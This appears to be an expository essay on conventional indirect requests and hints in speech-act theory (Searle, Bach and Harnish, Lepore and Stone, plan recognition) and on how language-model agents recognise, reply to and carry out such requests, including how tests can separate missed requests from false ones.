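# Conventional indirect requests and hints: how language models interpret them and whether they act on them

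## Requests that are not phrased as requests

A speaker makes an indirect request by performing some other act, usually asking a question or stating a fact. "Can you open the file?" is grammatically a question about the hearer's abilities, but the person who asks it generally wants the file open. A guest who says "It's cold in here" is stating a fact about the temperature, but may also be hoping that the host will shut the window. Philosophers began to analyse such sentences in the 1960s, and linguists and psychologists took them up in the 1970s. Indirect requests now matter in computing too, because people give instructions in everyday language to language models, many of which can edit files, move appointments and send messages as well as generate text.

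### Four wordings

Suppose that a finance manager is sitting at the far end of a meeting room. The screen on the wall shows a folder with a small preview of a spreadsheet. A software assistant hears the room through a microphone and can operate the computer behind the screen. The manager might say any of the following:

1. "Open the file."
2. "Can you open the file?"
3. "I can't read the figures from here."
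4. "I can't read the figures from here." The words are the same, but the assistant has just asked whether the totals match her printout, and she is already walking up to the screen to check.

"Open the spreadsheet" leaves an assistant very little to work out. "Can you open this spreadsheet?" has two possible readings, because the user could be asking whether the software supports that type of file, in which case a truthful "yes" would be a complete answer. If she says "I can't read the totals from here" while sitting in her chair, the assistant has to work out that she wants something, and then whether to open the spreadsheet, enlarge the preview or read the totals aloud. If she says it while walking to the screen, she wants nothing from the assistant and is only explaining why she needs a moment to answer someone's question. The best clue is that she is walking, which a program with only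 a microphone may not detect.

### Force and content

The vocabulary for describing these differences comes from *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), in which the English philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts within a single utterance. When one man says to another, "You can't do that," he has uttered words with a certain meaning, he has protested in uttering them, and he may have stopped the other man by uttering them. Austin called protesting, asking, promising, warning and requesting illocutionary acts, though most writers now call them speech acts.

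A speech act has a content and a force, which is the kind of act it is, such as requesting, asking or informing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three concern the door's being shut, but the first speaker asks whether it is, the second orders the hearer to shut it, and the third asserts that it is. A person can also know the force without knowing the content, for example by learning that somebody has made a promise but not what the promise was. Grammar does not determine the force. An employer could utter the declarative sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future" as a prediction, an order or a threat.

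The content of a request is the particular action that the speaker wants, which can differ from the content of the sentence she uses. The manager literally says that she cannot read some figures. If she is making a request, she wants the assistant to open a file. *Indirectness*, a survey of the field by Ruytenbeek (2024), describes a definition proposed by the linguist Mikhail Kissine, under which a request is indirect only if its content differs from the content of what the speaker says.

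The older and more common definition is based on grammar. English has three main sentence types, each with a typical use: declaratives for stating, interrogatives for asking, and imperatives for requesting. A direct request has the grammatical form of a request, usually an imperative. A request made with another sentence type is indirect. However, not every imperative is a request. Someone who says "Sleep well!" is not giving an instruction, and Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts* (2021), quotes "Hit me (and we all die)", which is a threat.

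Austin said little about indirectness, and the standard account is John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979), which describes a speaker who means what he says and also means something more. Searle's example is "I want you to do it", which the speaker means as a statement but mainly as a request. An ironic speaker, by contrast, does not mean the literal words. Indirectness and irony can also combine. A person who says "Could you make any more noise?" to a loud neighbour is not asking what the neighbour can do or requesting more noise.

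A hearer who takes a sentence only as a question or a statement, and not as a request, is reading it literally. This is a mistake only when the speaker meant more. A customer who is choosing between two programs and asks each one "Can you open the file?" may just want a yes or a no.

### Conventional forms and hints

Indirect requests fall into two broad groups. A conventional indirect request has a form that people habitually use for requesting, and it normally names the action: "Can you open the file?", "Could you open the file?", "I would like you to open the file". Searle linked many of these forms to the conditions that a request has to meet, such as the hearer's being able to do the thing. A hint is a non-conventional indirect request. Nothing in its form marks it as a request, and hints vary in how much they give away. For the hearer the contrast comes to this:

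A hearer learns from a conventional indirect request that the speaker wants something and what it is, but may have to infer both from a hint.

Writers use various labels for the same division. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), which concerns indirect speech acts that accompany pictures, adopts a scheme from the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues. It divides directives, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something, into direct, conventionally indirect and non-conventionally indirect ones. Ruytenbeek disputes where the line falls, arguing that "It's cold in here" is also conventional in one sense, since complaining about a bad state of affairs is a regular way of asking somebody to fix it. Ruytenbeek would rather ask which regular strategy a speaker has used than classify sentences as conventional or non-conventional.

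The hearer has to work out both force and content, and this distinction also matters outside this classification. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), a study of what people type to chatbots, records how a user frames a request separately from whether the user names the action. A user who pastes a page of text into a chatbot and types nothing else has neither framed a request nor named an action, but presumably wants something.

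A hint is a request only if the speaker means it as one and the hearer has some feasible way to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a diner who comments on the fine weather and secretly means "pass the salt". The diner has requested nothing, because no listener could work that out. Many remarks don't meet both conditions. Somebody who asks a friend "Do you intend to quit smoking?" probably hopes the friend will quit, but showing that hope doesn't amount to suggesting that the friend quit.

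The philosopher Bertolet, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, goes much further, holding that every supposed indirect speech act can be redescribed in this way. On this view, the manager at the far end of the table has revealed a wish, and we need not suppose that she has also made a request. Other philosophers have answered that such speakers do communicate the further act, and the dispute remains open. Bertolet's view is hard to accept for "Can you open the file, please?", where "please" makes little sense with a mere question about ability, but easier to accept for remarks about the figures. Whether the manager made a request or only revealed a wish, a considerate colleague would open the spreadsheet, because doing so is easy and harmless. If the remark had been "This folder is full of old drafts", the colleague would want to know whether the manager was telling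 them to delete the drafts or only revealing a wish.

### From text to action

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The model learns to do this through training instead of following rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, to make the next output slightly better.

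Written dialogue is full of exchanges in which one person says "Could you pass me that?" and the other says "Sure" or hands the thing over. A model that has learned to continue such text will tend to follow the question with compliance, even if no one has given it a rule about questions of ability. But at this stage the model only continues text, so after "Can you open the file?" it might just as well produce a second question or a line of narration, which also follow such sentences in books and on web pages.

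Developers then train the model further to behave like an assistant. They may give it examples of good replies to imitate, and may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises others. If raters compare two replies to "Can you summarise this letter?", a summary and "Yes, I can", almost all will choose the summary, and the training will make such replies more likely. If the user instead writes "This letter is very long", some raters would want a summary, while others would find it presumptuous and prefer a question or a word of sympathy. The training signal is therefore probably clearer for conventional forms than for hints. This is a guess based on how the method works, and only tests can show whether models differ in this way.

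Up to this point the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that let its output change files, messages, devices or records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "scaffolding" for these tools and the code that connects them to the model. In a typical design, that code gives the model the user's words and a description of each available tool. The model then generates either a message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and the details it needs, such as which file to open. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model generates a final reply.

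The same model generates both the sentence "I'll open that for you" and the call that opens the file as text, but only the call affects the file. An agent can produce either one without the other.

A misreading can do more harm when the model is an agent than when it is a chatbot. If a chatbot takes "Can you open the file?" literally and answers "Yes", the user only has to rephrase the request. An agent that mistakes a remark for a request may have moved a meeting or sent a message before the user notices.

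### Recognising, replying, carrying out

An agent can do well or badly at three separate things when it receives an indirect request: recognising the request (correctly identifying its force and content), replying suitably, and carrying it out.

Austin's lectures contain most of this division. Austin points out that a speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them in a certain sense. He calls this effect uptake, which means understanding both the meaning and the force of the words. Many speech acts also invite a response, which is a second act by another person, so "I ordered him and he obeyed" reports two events. Austin's "response" covers both words and deeds. This does little harm with human beings, since a person who says "Here you are" is usually holding out the salt, but with agents the words and the deed have to be treated separately.

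*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of email assistants, describes two opposite ways an assistant can mishandle a request. It may identify the task, call some of the right tools and reply fluently, but omit a necessary action without any sign of this in the conversation. It may also take an unsupported action, one for which the request gave no grounds. Chen and colleagues argue that a single success score hides the difference between these failures, and that they need different fixes.

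A test's design determines which of the three it measures. A multiple-choice question about what a speaker meant measures only recognition. Grading the wording of an answer measures the reply. To measure whether an agent carries out the request, a tester has to look at what the agent did. WorkBench, one benchmark that Chen and colleagues use, gives an agent simulated office tasks and counts a task as correct only if the agent's calls leave the simulated records in exactly the right state. A good mark on one kind of test does not guarantee a good mark on another. A model could pick "she wants the file open" from four options every time but, as an agent in the meeting room, respond to the same remark by apologizing for the small type instead of opening the file.

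An agent may also recognise a request and rightly decide not to act on it, for instance because it should ask first. A tester who sees only that the agent did not act cannot tell whether it recognised the request.

A hearer can misjudge in two ways whether the speaker is making a request. In a missed request, the hearer treats a request as a mere question or remark. For example, the manager says from her chair that she can't read the figures, and the assistant replies that the room is rather long. In a false request, the hearer finds a request where the speaker meant none, as when the manager is on her way to the screen and the assistant opens the file or, worse, emails her a copy. Recognizing a request but getting its content wrong is a separate error, as when the assistant reads the totals aloud to a manager who wanted to see them. Omitted and unsupported actions are separate too, because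 an agent can understand a request perfectly and then skip a step or add one.

Some tests treat confusing the direct and indirect readings of a sentence as a separate type of error. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) separates these errors from wrong answers that look random. The distinction is useful because a model that gives the literal reading has at least understood the sentence.

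It is easy to reduce either error by accepting more of the other. A program that acts only on imperatives will rarely mistake a remark for a request, but it will miss every indirect request. One that treats every remark as a request will miss none, so it would appear to recognize requests perfectly on a test that contains only indirect requests. To detect its false positives, the tester has to include the manager's sentence twice, once said from her chair and once on her way to the screen, with enough context for a hearer to tell the two apart.

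## What makes a request form conventional

English speakers have set phrases for making requests, such as "Can you open the file?" The hint "I can't read the figures from here" may also get the file opened, but it is not one of these phrases. Searle gave the best-known account of what the phrases have in common. Later writers have mostly agreed with him about which phrases belong to the set but have argued about how they work.

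### The conditions of a request

Searle began with the conditions that any request has to meet. The University of Mosul's *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), a set of lecture notes, lists them for a speaker S, a hearer H and an action A:

- Preparatory condition: H is able to do A.
- Sincerity condition: S wants H to do A.
- Propositional content condition: S speaks of A as something that H will do in the future.
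- Essential condition: the utterance counts as an attempt by S to get H to do A.

A user who tells a chatbot with no tools to open a file breaks the preparatory condition, and a parent who tells a child "Go on, slam the door again" breaks the sincerity condition. Searle noticed that most of the set phrases mention one of the first three conditions. A speaker can make an indirect request by asking whether the condition holds or by stating that it does, with one exception:

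| Condition | Asking | Stating |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | "Can you open the file?" | "You can open the file now." |
| Propositional content | "Will you open the file?" | "You will open the file." |
| Sincerity | no such form | "I would like you to open the file." |

"Do I want you to open the file?" fails as a request because the speaker already knows the answer. According to course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, a similar question and the statement "You want to pass the salt" both fail because neither works as an ordinary question or statement, so a speaker can't use it to make a request. Searle's account also covers sentences about the hearer's reasons for acting, such as "You ought to open the file" and "Why not open the file?"

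### From question to request

A hearer still has to get from a question about ability to a request for action. Searle set out ten steps for "Can you pass the salt?" If the manager in the meeting room says "Can you open the file?", the assistant's reasoning would run like this:

1. The manager has asked whether the assistant is able to open the file.
2. She is presumably cooperating in the conversation, so her question has some point.
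3. Nothing about the meeting suggests that she is interested in the assistant's abilities for their own sake.
4. She probably knows already that the answer is yes.
5. She is therefore probably not just asking a question. What else might she be doing?
6. Being able to do something is a preparatory condition for any request to do it.
7. A "yes" to her question would therefore mean that a preparatory condition for requesting the assistant to open the file holds.
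8. People in meetings look at spreadsheets, and they ask whoever is running the screen to open them.
9. She has therefore alluded to a condition of a request that she quite likely wants the assistant to carry out.
10. Since she has no other plausible purpose, she is probably requesting that the assistant open the file.

Step 2 comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that hearers interpret speakers by assuming they are cooperating. Steps 3, 4 and 8 are facts about the situation, and step 6 comes from the theory of speech acts. The conclusion is rightly only probable, because speakers sometimes mean the question literally, as when a customer is comparing two programs. In that case step 3 is false, and the reasoning stops there.

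Searle thought that step 4, in which the hearer infers that the speaker probably already knows the answer is yes, helped but was not essential. This matters more for requests to software than for requests to pass the salt, because diners know that their neighbours can pass it, while people often don't know what a program can do. Someone who asks whether a program can open a file may not know the answer and still want the file opened.

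### "Can you" and "Are you able to"

If the manager had asked "Are you able to open the file?", all ten steps of the derivation would still apply, because she would be asking about the same ability in the same room. Yet this wording works less well as a request and sounds more like a question about the software. Lepore and Stone's *Explicit Indirection* makes the same point with "Are you capable of passing the salt?" The derivation alone therefore can't explain why the choice of words matters.

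Putting "please" before the verb shows which forms speakers already treat as requests. "Can you please open it?" is ordinary English, but "Are you able to please open it?" is not, and "It's please getting late" is worse. Speakers put "please" directly before a verb when the verb names the action they are requesting. "Please" at the end of a sentence is a less reliable guide. Searle rejects "Are you able to do A, please?", but Bach and Harnish (1979), in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, accept it. They also accept "How old are you, please?", in which the speaker requests only an answer. Even so, a final "please" does not fit every sentence. Lepore and Stone contrast "I'd like a drink please" with the odd "I'm thirsty please".

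The linguist Jerrold Sadock collected other tests in the 1970s. Someone addressing a whole room can say "Will you wash the car, someone?" but not "When will you wash the car, someone?" A speaker can also give a reason for requesting, as in "Since I haven't finished these exams, will you start dinner?", but "when will you start dinner?" would sound wrong there. Bach and Harnish doubt that the last test is purely grammatical. "Since I'm chewing gum, will you start dinner?" is also odd, but only because people can cook while chewing gum.

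### Where the convention lies

Sadock concluded in 1974 that "Can you open the file?" has two meanings, much as "bank" does. Hearers originally inferred a request from the question, and after enough repetition the request became a second meaning. This explains why nobody notices going through ten steps. At dinner, people immediately hear "Can you pass the salt?" as a request, while a patient recovering from polio immediately hears it as a question when a physical therapist asks it. The other meaning doesn't come to mind in either case. Sadock's account also explains the trouble with "able to", because idioms tend to lose their special meaning when reworded. "He spilled the beans" can no longer mean that he gave away a secret if "legumes" replaces "beans".

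The replies people give are harder for Sadock to explain. Someone who hears "Could you be quiet?" can answer "I could, but I won't." Bach and Harnish say this is annoying because the hearer has answered the literal question and ignored the request. But there would be no literal question to answer if the speaker had made only a request. Searle added that most idioms lose their meaning when translated word for word, whereas "Could you give me the salt?" becomes a normal French request, "Pourriez-vous me donner le sel?" And "I'd like some mustard, please" doesn't name an action, so Bach and Harnish ask whether the verb in its supposed hidden imperative would be "give", "pass" or "spread".

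Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, kept to one meaning per sentence and explained indirect requests by conventions of usage. Conventions of language give a sentence its literal meaning, while conventions of usage govern what people do with the sentence, given that meaning. Italians, for example, answer the telephone with "Pronto", which still means "ready". On Morgan's view, a hearer could work out that "Can you open the file?" is a request, but doesn't need to, because the phrase has become associated with requesting. Linguists call this short-circuited implicature, where an implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. Horn and Bayer (1984) developed the idea further in *Short-circuited implicature*. It explains both why such requests are understood quickly and why replies can still address the literal question.

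Morgan's appeal to conventions of usage faces a dilemma that Bach and Harnish raised against Searle, who had also appealed to them. If these conventions are merely customs, then English speakers just seldom make requests with "Are you able to", and that doesn't explain why "Are you able to please open it?" sounds wrong instead of just unusual. If they are conventions in a stricter sense, a phrase counts as a request only because everyone believes that it does. But a hearer who had never met the phrase could still work out the request.

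Bach and Harnish's own proposal is standardisation, which requires less than a convention. A form is standard for requesting in a community when two things are true:

- The members mutually believe that people who use the form generally intend a request. (A belief is mutual when everyone holds it and takes the others to hold it.)
- When someone uses the form where its literal force alone would make no sense as communication, that person generally does intend a request.

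Precedent lets the hearer skip the reasoning, or fall back on it if precedent fails. The speaker still asks a question, but it is openly insincere, and she relies on the hearer to notice that she doesn't want an answer. This also makes the form polite, because she makes the request without stating it directly. Of all the accounts, this one is the easiest to connect with language models, because they can learn precedents from their training text without going through Searle's steps, though that wouldn't show that they have anything like mutual beliefs.

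"Please" is a serious problem for Bach and Harnish. If "Can you pass the salt?" is grammatically just a question, "please" should not be able to appear inside it. They therefore hold that "Can you please pass the salt?" is not strictly grammatical, only acceptable through long use, and they admit that this is hardly an explanation. It is also a strong claim to make about a sentence that English speakers use every day. They remark that "able" draws attention to the ability and away from the action, which is plausible but brief.

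*Indirect Speech Acts* (Asher and Lascarides, 2001) compares sentences with words to explain why "can you" is a conventional request form and "are you able to" is not. English speakers don't say "stealer" because "thief" already exists, although anyone could work out what "stealer" meant. Similarly, an established request form can block its paraphrases from serving as requests, even when a hearer could work out the request from general principles. The comparison also helps explain why people can reply to the literal question. Just as "book" can refer to both a physical object and a text, "Can you open the file?" can be both a question and a request, two types that would normally exclude each other. The account's weak point is that blocking is selective. "Can you", "could you", "will you" and "would you" are all used for requests, so a theorist has to explain why "can you" blocks "are you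 able to" but not the others. Differences in politeness may be part of the answer.

Asher and Lascarides still suppose that the hearer reasons her way to a coherent whole. Lepore and Stone drop the reasoning altogether and hold that English grammar itself supplies both parts. They write the meaning of a "can" request as

?◊p ; if (⊳◊p) (!p)

Let *p* be "the assistant opens the file". The diamond means "it is possible that", the question mark raises an issue, the triangle adds information, the exclamation mark sets a preference, and the semicolon means "and then". The manager thus asks whether the assistant can open the file, and then expresses a preference that it do so if it can.

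The formula is easier to follow with three possible situations: the assistant can open the file and does, it can but doesn't, or it can't. The manager's utterance expresses a preference for the first over the second and leaves the third unranked. A reply of "yes" rules out the third, so the preference becomes unconditional. A reply of "no" rules out the first two, and it is as though she had never expressed a preference. The form is polite because a hearer can say "Sorry, it won't open" without refusing the request.

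Lepore and Stone treat the sentence as ambiguous, since it can also mean ?◊p alone. For example, "Can you play Chopin's E minor prelude?" can be a question about someone's skill or an invitation to play. Unlike Sadock, they keep the question as part of the request meaning, which explains why someone can reply "I could, but I won't."

In Lepore and Stone's best example, a woman at the desk of a yoga studio wants a place in a class that often fills up. If she asks "Can I still get a spot in tomorrow's 6:30 class?", the clerk may well say "Sure. You're in." If she asks "Is it still possible to reserve a spot in tomorrow's 6:30 class?", a polite clerk says "It is. Would you like one?" The clerk can guess what she wants equally well in both cases. Lepore and Stone explain the difference by saying that she expresses a preference with the first question and only makes it obvious with the second,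 and that a polite hearer asks before acting on a preference he has merely inferred. The same distinction would be useful to an agent that can make bookings. However, the distinction may not have to come from grammar, because clerks might have picked up the two replies by habit, as Bach and Harnish would expect.

The traditional objection is Grice's, that theorists should not add meanings to a language when general reasoning is enough. Lepore and Stone answer that it is not enough, because no general principle identifies exactly which forms work as requests. Luzondo Oyón and Mairal Usón (2021), in *(Indirect) requests in Natural Language Processing*, go further and conclude that "Can you X?" is not indirect, since its form now leads straight to the request. On this basis they proposed a way of handling requests in FunGramKB, an existing knowledge base for language-processing software, but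 had not yet implemented it. FunGramKB would store "Can you X?" as a grammatical pattern and interpret "I'm hungry" using scripts that describe everyday situations.

Nearly all of these writers think that the forms began as inferences of roughly the kind Searle described and became conventional through use. They disagree more about how the forms work now. The "please" evidence suggests that the convention is part of what speakers know about particular words, which favors Lepore and Stone over Bach and Harnish. But Searle's conditions explain why so many of the forms mention a condition of requesting, and Lepore and Stone's grammar does not.

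### Choosing a form for the occasion

Under the obstacle hypothesis, which the psychologist Raymond Gibbs proposed in *What makes some indirect speech acts conventional?* (1986), the best set phrase for a request is the one that names the most likely obstacle to the hearer's compliance. A passer-by may not know the time, so people ask "Do you know what time it is?" A shop may have run out of batteries, so they ask "Do you have any batteries?" A friend may be reluctant to lend a car, so they ask "Would you mind lending me your car?" The manager might ask "Can you open the file?" if the format is unusual, and "Do you have access to the file?" if the folder may be locked.

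If Gibbs is right, a form is conventional only for a particular type of situation. "Do you have any batteries?" is a normal way to start buying some in a shop, but at a friend's house it may be a request to borrow some or only a question. The hypothesis does not explain why "Are you able to" is less conventional than "Can you", since both refer to the same obstacle. It also fits badly with requests for the salt, which people phrase in terms of ability even when no one doubts that the hearer can pass it. A defender could reply that "can" covers almost any obstacle, which makes it a good choice when none stands out.

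### Three hard cases

Some sentences only partly fit the definition of a conventional indirect request. Suppose a user attaches two documents and types "Do you know how to merge these?" Her strategy is conventional, because she names an action and asks about a preparatory condition for it (knowing how is a kind of ability). But her wording isn't conventional, because "Do you know how to please merge these?" is bad English. The question also leaves open whether she wants the merged document or instructions for merging the two herself.

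"I need this translated" is a better candidate. Luzondo Oyón and Mairal Usón include "I need X" in their list of conventional forms, and "I need this translated, please" sounds natural. The speaker says what she wants done, as in "I would like you to open the file", but she doesn't say who should do it. If she types the sentence into a translation program, she obviously wants the program to do it. If she says it to a colleague who speaks only English, she is probably hoping for the name of a translator. The form makes it fairly clear that she is making a request, but the hearer needs context to work out part of what she is requesting.

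"Why don't you open the file?" could be a request or a suggestion. Sadock classed "Why don't you...?" with suggestions. A speaker can include herself in it, as in "Why don't we go to the movies?", which is impossible with "Won't you...?", and adding "please" is doubtful at best, as in "Why don't you please go to the movies?" Bach and Harnish call this evidence weak, partly because people answer "OK" to suggestions and commands alike. Still, the form is clearly conventional for something other than asking for a reason. A hearer who replies "Because I'm tired" is being as much of a smart aleck as one who answers "Could you...?" with "I could, but I won't." Between friends, the form is usually a suggestion. A software assistant gains nothing by opening a file, so a user who says this to one is probably making a request, unless the assistant has just failed to open the file and she wants to know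 why.

### Degrees, and other languages

Different tests classify the hard cases differently because conventionality has more than one component. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whose work *Indirectness* reviews, separated conventions of means from conventions of form. A convention of means is a recognised strategy for requesting, such as mentioning a preparatory condition. A convention of form concerns the exact wording. Clark's examples come from telephone calls to liquor stores. "Could you tell me the price for a fifth of Jim Beam?" uses a recognised strategy in a recognised wording. A caller who asks whether the bottle costs more than a certain sum may also want to hear the price, but she has mentioned no condition of requesting.

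"Can you open the file?" is conventional in both means and form, while "Are you able to open the file?" uses the same means without the conventional form. "Do you know how to merge these?" is much the same, but it also leaves some doubt about what the user wants done. "It's getting late" has no fixed wording and mentions no condition of requesting, so the hearer must infer any request from the situation alone. There is therefore a boundary between conventional requests and hints, but it is blurred, and a test that sorts sentences into two categories will have to classify some borderline cases arbitrarily.

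Means seem to carry over between languages better than forms do. The French request for salt works as the English one does, but Searle reported that "Can you hand me that book?", translated word for word into Czech, sounds very odd as a request. Lepore and Stone cite a Japanese request, "Kikasete itadakemasen ka?", which literally means something like "Can't you do us the favour of having us listen?" A foreigner who knew Searle's conditions might guess its purpose, since it mentions ability, but would be unlikely to come up with it. Other conventional formulas are even harder for a foreigner to interpret. Hungarians apologise by saying "Ne haragudjon" ("Don't be angry"), which an English speaker could easily take for an attempt to calm someone down.

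## Hints and what they leave open

Luzondo Oyón and Mairal Usón point out that the hearer has to rely on context alone to interpret a hint such as "It is getting kind of late". The sentence doesn't have the form of a request and, like many hints, doesn't name an action.

### The directness scale

Blum-Kulka's three levels of directness belong to the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. In the 1980s she, Juliane House, Gabriele Kasper and other linguists compared how speakers of several languages make requests and apologies. They divided the three levels into nine types, from the most direct to the least:

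| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Imperative | "Open the file." |
| Direct | Statement that one is asking | "I'm asking you to open the file." |
| Direct | Softened statement that one is asking | "I'd like to ask you to open the file." |
| Direct | Statement of obligation | "You'll have to open the file." |
| Direct | Statement of a wish | "I want you to open the file." |
| Conventionally indirect | Suggestion formula | "How about opening the file?" |
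| Conventionally indirect | Question about a preparatory condition | "Can you open the file?" |
| Hint | Strong hint | "The file is still closed." |
| Hint | Mild hint | "I left my glasses in the office." |

Unlike Searle, the project counted "I want you to open the file" as direct. The two schemes agree about hints.

A strong hint mentions something that bears on the wanted action, such as the file, and a mild hint does not. When the manager hints mildly about the spreadsheet by saying "I left my glasses in the office", the assistant has to work out that she can't see well and that the preview is small. The line between the two kinds is not sharp. "I wish we had some fresh air" counts as a strong hint to open a window and "The air feels stuffy" as a mild one, though both mention air. The grade also depends on what the speaker wants. If the manager wants someone to fetch her glasses, her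 remark is a strong hint. Analysts therefore have to decide what the request is before they grade the hint, and so do people who build tests on the scale, which one benchmark for language models uses.

The nine types are probably not evenly spaced in directness. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka described particular situations to informants and had them rate how direct various requests were. Conventional indirect forms averaged 3.0 in Hebrew and 2.7 in English, much closer to the direct end of the scale than to the indirect end. In context, people hear "Can you open the file?" as a fairly plain request. Going from "Can you" to a hint probably reduces clarity for the hearer far more than going from an imperative to "Can you".

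### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single scale also doesn't show what the hearer is unsure about. In *Towards an analysis of opaque utterances*, Weizman (1985) placed hints on two scales, illocutionary opacity (how unclear the force is) and propositional opacity (how unclear the content is).

A hint can leave open whether the speaker is requesting something, what she wants done, or both. If someone says "Please, it's cold in here", the "please" makes it clear that she is requesting something, but she may want the window shut, the heating turned up or a blanket. If a manager says "Has anyone opened the file?", she names an action but may not be requesting it. She may want someone to open the file, or she may be worried that somebody has already changed it. "It's getting late" leaves open both whether the speaker is making a request and what she wants done.

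A hearer unsure of the force could ask "Did you want something?", while one unsure only of the content could ask "Shall I open it or read it out?" Strong and mild hints differ mostly in content. "The file is still closed" identifies the object that matters, but the manager could be expressing relief that nobody has touched it rather than making a request.

### "It's getting late" in four situations

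The same three words can lead to four different outcomes, depending on what the hearer knows:

| Speaker and hearer | Facts the hearer needs | What the hearer does |
|---|---|---|
| A host to dinner guests | It is nearly midnight, the meal is over, and hosts seldom tell guests outright to leave. | The guests say thank you and go home. |
| A parent to a child | It is past the child's bedtime, the child is still playing, and the parent decides when the child goes to bed. | The child puts the toys away and goes to bed. |
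| A user to a calendar agent | It is 9:40 p.m., she has a call with a colleague at ten, and she has said that she must get up at five. | The agent moves the call, once it has a new time for it. |
| A user making small talk | She has finished her work, has no more appointments and has been describing the sunset. | The assistant replies in kind and changes nothing. |

The guests rely on a custom, and the child relies on a household rule. If the parent says "It's getting late" at eight o'clock every evening, the child may come to hear it much as other people hear "Go to bed", and the remark may become a convention between them. The meaning also depends on the roles of speaker and listener. A guest who says the same words to the host is usually announcing that she is about to leave, and is at most asking for her coat.

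In the calendar case, the agent can look up the time and the appointment, but it has information about the early start only if the user has mentioned it. If she hasn't, her sentence could equally mean that she would like to finish planning her week tomorrow. In the small-talk case, a single calendar entry would make a request plausible, so an agent that receives the sentence without the calendar cannot tell the two cases apart.

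### From the remark to the obstacle

Hearers interpret a hint by working out what the speaker is trying to achieve. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) described a program that did this, using a technique now called plan recognition.

It reverses ordinary planning. A planner begins with a goal, looks for an action that would bring it about, and then looks for ways to meet that action's preconditions, which are the things that must be true before anyone can perform it. An observer begins with the action and reasons towards the goal. The program's rules for doing so included these:

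- If a person wants an action done, she plausibly wants its effects.
- If she wants a precondition of some action to hold, she plausibly wants that action done.
- If she wants to know whether something is true, she plausibly wants it to be true. (Another rule allows that she wants it to be false.)

A speaker who asks "Do you have the salt?" wants to know whether the hearer has it, so she plausibly wants him to have it. Having the salt is a precondition of passing it, so she plausibly wants him to pass it.

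With a hint, the hearer has to supply more of the chain. When the manager says from her chair "I can't read the figures from here", the assistant could reason as follows:

1. She has told the assistant that she can't read the figures.
2. People seldom mention such a thing unless it matters to them, so she probably wants to read them.
3. To read them from her chair, she needs them to be large.
4. They are small, because the file is closed and the screen shows only a preview. This is the obstacle.
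5. The assistant can remove the obstacle by opening the file.
6. She therefore plausibly wants the assistant to open the file.

In Searle's derivation for "Can you open the file?", the speaker names the action in the question. Here the action first appears in step 5, and the assistant infers it from what is on the screen and what software can do.

Since each rule yields only a plausible conclusion, Perrault and Allen's program rated the competing plans. It lowered a plan's rating if the hearer could not carry out the action or if the desired effect already existed. An assistant using this method would give opening the file a lower rating if the file were already open. When several incompatible conclusions were possible at one point, the program divided the rating among them. The manager's remark could lead to opening the file, enlarging the preview or reading the figures aloud, so the rating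 would be divided among these plans, which would not happen with "Can you open the file?"

Perrault and Allen tested the program by having it play an information clerk at a railway station. It handled all the examples in their paper, including "John asked me to ask you to leave", which can be a request to leave or just a report of what John did. But the program had few goals to consider because people at a station information desk have few, whereas someone who says "It's getting late" at home could have any of hundreds of goals.

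### An early test in a card game

In *The Pragmatics of Indirect Commands in Collaborative Discourse*, Lamm and Eric (2017) studied hints using 1,266 transcripts of an online two-player game in which the players' goal was known and a computer logged every move. The players explore a maze with cards scattered through it, type messages to each other, and try to collect six consecutive cards of one suit. Each player can hold only three cards and see only those nearby, so neither can win alone.

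In one game, Player 1 had the three, four and six of hearts, and Player 2, who had two cards of other suits, agreed that they should collect hearts. Player 1 then wrote that there was a five of hearts in the top left corner. Player 2 picked it up and confirmed having it. Player 1 hadn't mentioned any action or who should perform it. But Player 1 couldn't take the five without dropping one of three useful cards, an obstacle that Player 2 could remove because Player 2 had nothing worth keeping.

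Players mainly used imperatives, such as "drop the 2", for most actions in the game. But to get a partner to pick up a card, they most often just stated where it was. These statements made up nearly half of all commands to pick something up.

Lamm and Eric took 94 statements of a card's location that could be either information or a command when read alone. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict whether the partner would respond by fetching the card, saying they would fetch it, or asking exactly where it was. In the remaining cases, the speaker fetched the card or nobody did. They scored the classifiers by F1, which reaches 100 only if a classifier finds every such response and raises no false alarms.

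Random guessing, weighted by how often partners responded, scored 23.5. A classifier that used pairs of neighbouring words from the whole conversation (2,916 features) scored 58.9. One that used only whether the speaker, but not the partner, had three cards of the right suit that could belong to a winning set scored 82.3. One that used only whether the card fitted a goal the players had stated scored 76.2. Combining these two features gave 77.7, perhaps because they overlap.

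Lamm and Eric tested the classifiers on only about 19 statements, a fifth of the data, so one or two different predictions could have changed the order of the best classifiers. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the same statement leads to action in some states of the game and not in others, and that knowing what the speaker is unable to do helps predict whether it will.

### Why people hint

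The card players hinted because it was quick and their partners could work out the rest. In other settings hinting looks inefficient, since a hearer can easily miss the point. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained this kind of hinting as politeness. In their theory, people want others to think well of them and to leave them free to act as they choose, two wants they called "face". A request threatens the hearer's freedom. To reduce the threat, a speaker can go "off record", using words she could claim meant something else. A guest who says "I'm thirsty" can deny that she asked for water, though she can't deny that she is thirsty. The host can bring her a glass or change the subject without refusing anything.

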